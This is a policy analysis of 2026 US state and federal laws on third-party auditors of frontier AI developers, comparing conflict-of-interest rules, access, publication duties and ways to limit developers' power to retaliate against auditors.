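California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on September 9 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit must be registered. A covered audit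 checks the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a nonprofit that only tests whether a model can write malware is probably exempt.

SB 813 changed a lot before it reached the governor, and LegiScan's *Independent verification organizations* (2026) lists three rounds of amendments in August alone. The July version would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The state Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law requires an existing agency to write the standards and to consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

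California legislators had tried to require audits before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in July that legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, and from a law on companion chatbots. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and to what standard. If so, the new laws could make it easier to pass a mandate. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects more required audits to follow.

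Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing IVOs and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Connecticut went further with a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from an approved IVO would help a company in court but not fully shield it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

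In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. The draft would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs, and would require large frontier developers to retain one twice a year. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It would override state laws that impose new audit duties on developers, BillTrack50 reported, so it could replace the Illinois mandate before auditors have done much work under it.

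| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audit | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | Yes, twice a year |
| Who picks and pays | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | The developer, choosing among licensed IVOs |
| Barred conflicts | Financial interests in each other; pay that depends on the result | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit; for IVOs, pay that depends on the result | Left to the licensing center |
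| Publication | Summary and redacted report | No duty to publish the audit | Periodic summaries of combined findings |
| Who disciplines the auditor | Nobody, under this act | The state, by suspension or removal | The licensing center |
| Auditor's own liability | No special rule | No special rule | None in the California committee's summary |

### What the auditor has to judge

An Illinois auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including whether it has followed its own published safety framework. The developer writes that framework, so it can make a clean report more likely by promising less. For example, a developer that promises to have two outside teams test every model can fail the audit by using only one team, while an auditor will struggle to fault a developer that promises only "appropriate" testing.

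Limiting an audit to whether a developer did what it promised protects the auditor, because records can prove that the developer skipped a promised test. The developer would have little chance of winning a defamation suit over that finding.

The FRONTIER Act would require a harder judgment. IVOs would assess whether a very large developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill. The public needs to know this more than whether a company kept its promises. But there is no settled way to measure these risks, so a developer could dispute the verdict much more easily.

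### Next year's contract and next year's job

Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's result. The payment rule doesn't cover the prospect of future contracts. For example, if an auditor earns $2 million a year and hopes for four more annual contracts, $8 million in future fees depends on the developer's goodwill, even though this year's fee is fixed.

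The Illinois act also forbids retaliation for reporting dangers or violations, but it protects only the developer's own employees. The developer can replace an outside auditor without giving a reason, even if the auditor has reported the same danger.

California's AB 1405 has more detailed conflict rules. An auditor may not examine a system or process that it designed or operated for the client. It also may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the audited matter in the previous 12 months. But the law expressly provides that reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a prohibited interest.

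The law's rule on auditors' future jobs became weaker during drafting. Earlier versions barred an auditor from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after signing the report. Few people have the skills for this work, and a longer ban might lead some of them to refuse to become auditors. Still, dropping the post-audit ban entirely seems like a mistake, because AI companies can pay far more than most evaluators can.

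### Access, redactions and publication

Illinois gives auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. This improves on voluntary evaluation, in which the developer decides what to show. However, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict taking notes or keeping copies. An auditor without notes would find it hard to defend its conclusions if they were disputed a year later.

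The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact material to protect trade secrets or national security, or for other specified reasons, but not to avoid embarrassment. It must describe and justify each redaction. But the developer makes the redactions itself, and the copy it must send to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency is also redacted. The act doesn't assign an outsider to check whether the redactions are fair, a job METR did for Anthropic in 2025.

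Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, which does not have to publish it. The report must list any material gaps in the auditor's access. This list would help buyers and regulators a lot if they saw it.

### Discipline and liability

The Illinois act sets penalties for developers but none for careless or dishonest auditors. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation, such as failing to hire an auditor, and up to $3 million for each later one. An audit could easily cost more than $1 million, so a developer might save money by skipping its first one, although few would want the publicity.

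In California, the state agency may investigate complaints about a registered auditor, remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. The grounds for suspending an IVO will include conflicts of interest, poor records and conduct that casts doubt on its competence. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

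Any individual can file a misconduct report under AB 1405, including an employee of a developer that has just received an adverse verdict from the auditor. Answering a complaint costs much less than defending a lawsuit, but an auditor that loses its registration can't conduct covered audits in California. The agency must give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem before removing the auditor from the register. That should stop most spiteful complaints from succeeding, though they could still be a nuisance.

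None of these state laws limits the liability an auditor might have to a developer or a victim. The Illinois act preserves claims people already have under other laws but creates no new right for individuals to sue over violations of the act. Under SB 813, an audit done to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The auditor's findings could therefore help or hurt the developer in court, which gives the developer another reason to care about them.

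### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on September 29, 2026. They agreed to monitor risks, put safety controls in place and have outside auditors or evaluators check them, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

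The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. Missing the deadline would break no law, but it would annoy a government that buys AI and can restrict its export. A company that falsely claimed to have met the deadline might face a deception case like the one the Federal Trade Commission brought against Evolv.

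Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before its deadline for finishing the standards that the auditor would presumably check, so the company might ask the auditor to help write them. Desai warned that a firm that helped design a developer's controls may not be objective about them. She also pointed out that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts. This omission matters even though her company sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter qualifications.

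It is unclear whether Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture's Faculty or OpenAI's six-week pilot with Transluce would count as hiring an auditor. Anthropic and Accenture also plan to invest together in evaluation, which a strict definition of independence might rule out.

### Pooled or public money

Anthropic itself has suggested that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, as an alternative to developers paying their own evaluators. It made the suggestion in a policy framework released in June and quoted by the California Assembly committee. It also proposed that evaluators be free to publish concerns about a developer's conduct during a review, as long as they protect confidential information.

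Illinois already has most of what it would need to pool audit fees. The state charges each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering the act. If, for illustration, eight developers each needed a $3 million audit, the state could collect $24 million from them and pay the auditors itself. Each developer would spend the same as before but could not withhold the fee or offer an auditor extra work in return for leniency.

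Evaluators depend on developers for more than money. METR takes no money from the companies it tests, but it said that its relationships with them affected its judgment calls. If developers could choose which auditor received money from the pool, lenient auditors would still win most of the work. Government funding brings a different risk, because a legislature can cut an auditor's budget after an embarrassing report. A compulsory levy seems better than an annual grant because it is harder to cut.

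### Assignment by a regulator

If a regulator chooses the auditor, a developer can no longer punish it for an unfavorable finding by hiring a different one. In finance, for example, British regulators can already appoint an outside expert to examine a bank and make the bank pay.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign a credit rating agency to each new structured bond, such as one backed by a bundle of mortgages, instead of letting the issuer pick. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a study, and regulators did not later adopt an assignment system. AI developers would probably oppose having auditors assigned to them, and they could reasonably say that they should have some control over who sees their most valuable secrets.

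More fundamentally, an auditor with guaranteed work has less reason to get better at it. AI evaluators also specialize, so a random draw could send hacking experts to judge whether a model can help make a pathogen. A regulator could avoid the worst mismatches by drawing from a short list of firms qualified for each subject, and could let the developer strike one firm for a stated security reason.

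Assigning auditors to developers also gives the regulator power over the auditors. A government that wanted a favored domestic company to release a model quickly could stop assigning strict auditors. This would be easier to detect if the regulator published its list of eligible auditors and its method of choosing from that list.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators embedded at a developer can notice a danger months before there is a finished model to test, and the developer can't easily prepare everything they might see in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at power plants, normally for no more than seven years at one plant so that they don't become too attached to it.

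AI developers invite embedded evaluators and can ask them to leave, whereas nuclear inspectors have a legal right to be on site. Embedding under a voluntary contract may therefore make an evaluator more dependent on the developer, especially once the evaluator has hired staff for the assignment. Lawmakers could fix this by giving evaluators a right of entry that the developer cannot withdraw because of what they report.

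A legal right wouldn't solve the other problem, that people who work together every day tend to become friendly. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed an examiner named Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs and dismissed her in 2012. She sued, saying her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her suit on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

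If her account is accurate, even a regulator with great power over a bank became reluctant to upset it. An embedded AI evaluator would have far less power, so it would be under more pressure to get along with the developer. Regularly replacing the evaluator's staff helps, though each new team has to spend time learning how the developer works.

### An overseer for the auditors

After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board registers the firms that audit US public companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine them or bar them from the business. Compulsory fees fund the board, so an accounting firm can't win leniency by threatening to switch to another overseer.

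With a similar body for AI, an auditor would have more to lose by passing a system that should have failed. A timid auditor could also more easily refuse a client who wants a softer report, by explaining that it could lose its license. The federal proposals include part of this idea. Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, praised the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a verifier's license when its work "does not hold up in the field".

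An overseer needs standards to judge an audit against, however. Accounting has thousands of pages of them, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to score a model that cheats. Without agreed standards, an inspector might check whether the paperwork was complete and ignore whether the tests were any good. Waiting for real-world use to show that an audit was wrong is a poor alternative, because the first clear failure could be a catastrophe.

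Inspectors also need good records. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argued that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The Illinois rule that lets developers restrict note-taking would make an overseer's job harder by limiting the records available.

Overseers can also be corrupted. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential information about which of its audits the US board planned to inspect, partly by hiring people from the board. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. But investigators caught the firm, and the Enron scandal had happened when auditors had no such overseer.

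### Testing by the government

A government tester doesn't need a developer's business, and a lawsuit is unlikely to bankrupt it. It can also use classified knowledge about weapons that a private evaluator doesn't have. Developers can currently retaliate against the UK AI Security Institute by withholding their next model, but they could not do this to a government tester if the law required them to submit their models.

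Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that AI should be regulated much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

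The Federal Aviation Administration's history is an argument against relying on a government tester. The agency let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency that can't match a company's expertise or salaries may defer to the company. AI developers have an even larger advantage, since they can outbid the government for researchers and computing power.

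Politics could also bias verdicts. A government might approve a risky model because it wants to beat China, or fail a safe one because its maker had criticized the president. Career staff, published methods and a right to appeal would reduce the danger. Letting private evaluators test the same model would also help, since a politically biased verdict would then be easier to spot.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

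The AI Frontiers essay objects that under most IVO proposals, developers would choose and pay the organizations that certify them. It recommends requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments.

Suppose, for illustration, that a law required $10 billion of coverage, and an evaluator's findings raised an insurer's estimate of the yearly chance of a full claim from 0.1% to 0.5%. The insurer's expected cost would rise from $10 million to $50 million a year, so it would expect to lose an extra $40 million a year if it ignored the findings and kept its old price. An insurer would therefore want an evaluator that finds problems. For the same reason, American insurers have been inspecting the steam boilers they insure since the 19th century.

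A developer could still shop for a more lenient insurer. Unlike most auditors that give a false pass, an insurer that won business by being lenient would eventually have to pay for its mistakes. But because disasters are rare, it might collect premiums for ten years before discovering that it had charged too little, and its managers might have left with their bonuses by then.

The most serious objection is that an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. An insurer with a $10 billion limit would pay the same amount for a $10 billion accident as for a $1 trillion one, so it would have no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeded the limit. The same problem arose early in nuclear power, where private insurers would not cover the full cost of a major accident. In 1957 Congress responded with a law that required insurance and capped the industry's liability.

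Insurance could make evaluators more accurate, but it might not make their reports public. An insurer that would have to pay a victim's claim has a strong reason to keep an adverse finding from the victim's lawyers. A law that relied on insurance would therefore need a separate rule requiring publication. It would also need to keep developers liable for harm, because if a safe harbor blocked claims against them, their insurers would have little to lose from an inaccurate evaluation.

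### What limits a developer's power to retaliate

A developer can punish an auditor for an adverse verdict by dropping it, denying it access or suing it. The developer can also limit the damage by keeping the report confidential. Most of the 2026 measures barely affect a developer's power to drop or sue an auditor.

| Measure | Dropping the auditor | Denying access | Suing | Hiding the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
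| Illinois SB 315 | No limit | Limited during the audit | No limit | Limited by the duty to publish |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No limit | No limit, but the auditor reports gaps | No limit | No limit |
| White House accord | No legal limit | No legal limit | No legal limit | No legal limit |
| Pooled funding | Limited only if developers don't choose | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Assignment by a regulator | Prevented | Limited only if the law requires access | No limit | No limit |
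| Embedded evaluators | Limited only by a legal right of entry | Limited only by a legal right of entry | No limit | No limit |
| Public overseer | No direct limit | No direct limit | No limit | No direct limit |
| Compulsory government testing | Prevented | Prevented | Harder | Up to the government |
| Mandatory insurance | Harder, if the insurer chooses | Harder, since refusal may cost coverage | No limit | No limit |

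Illinois does the most among the enacted laws, because its auditors have a legal right to the materials they need and the public will see at least part of what they find. California's conflict rules are worth having, but they cover conflicts an auditor has when it starts the job, such as ties to a former employer or its own earlier work, and don't limit what the developer can do to it afterwards. The Illinois requirement to disclose conflicts has the same limit, because telling readers about a conflict doesn't make the auditor less afraid of losing the client.

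Legislators could limit a developer's power to drop its auditor while still letting it choose one. EU law lets companies dismiss their financial auditors only on proper grounds, which exclude disagreements over accounting or audit procedures. In the United States, a public company that changes auditors must disclose any significant recent disagreements with the former auditor, which then states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. US law also forbids a company's officers from coercing its auditor. SB 315 contains none of these rules, although all of them would be easy to add.

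Limits on dismissing auditors would work badly with one-year contracts, because a developer could let the contract run out. A single five-year term that the developer can't renew would be better. The auditor would have no renewal to hope for and little fear of dismissal, much like the evaluator in the decision model whose client could not drop it. A developer with an incompetent auditor could ask the regulator for permission to replace it.

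A long term of appointment wouldn't help the evaluators that now test models by invitation, because no law requires developers to work with them. Unless they become official auditors, they would need a legal right of access that continues after an unfavorable evaluation. The EU's code of practice comes closest to providing one, but only for developers that sign it.
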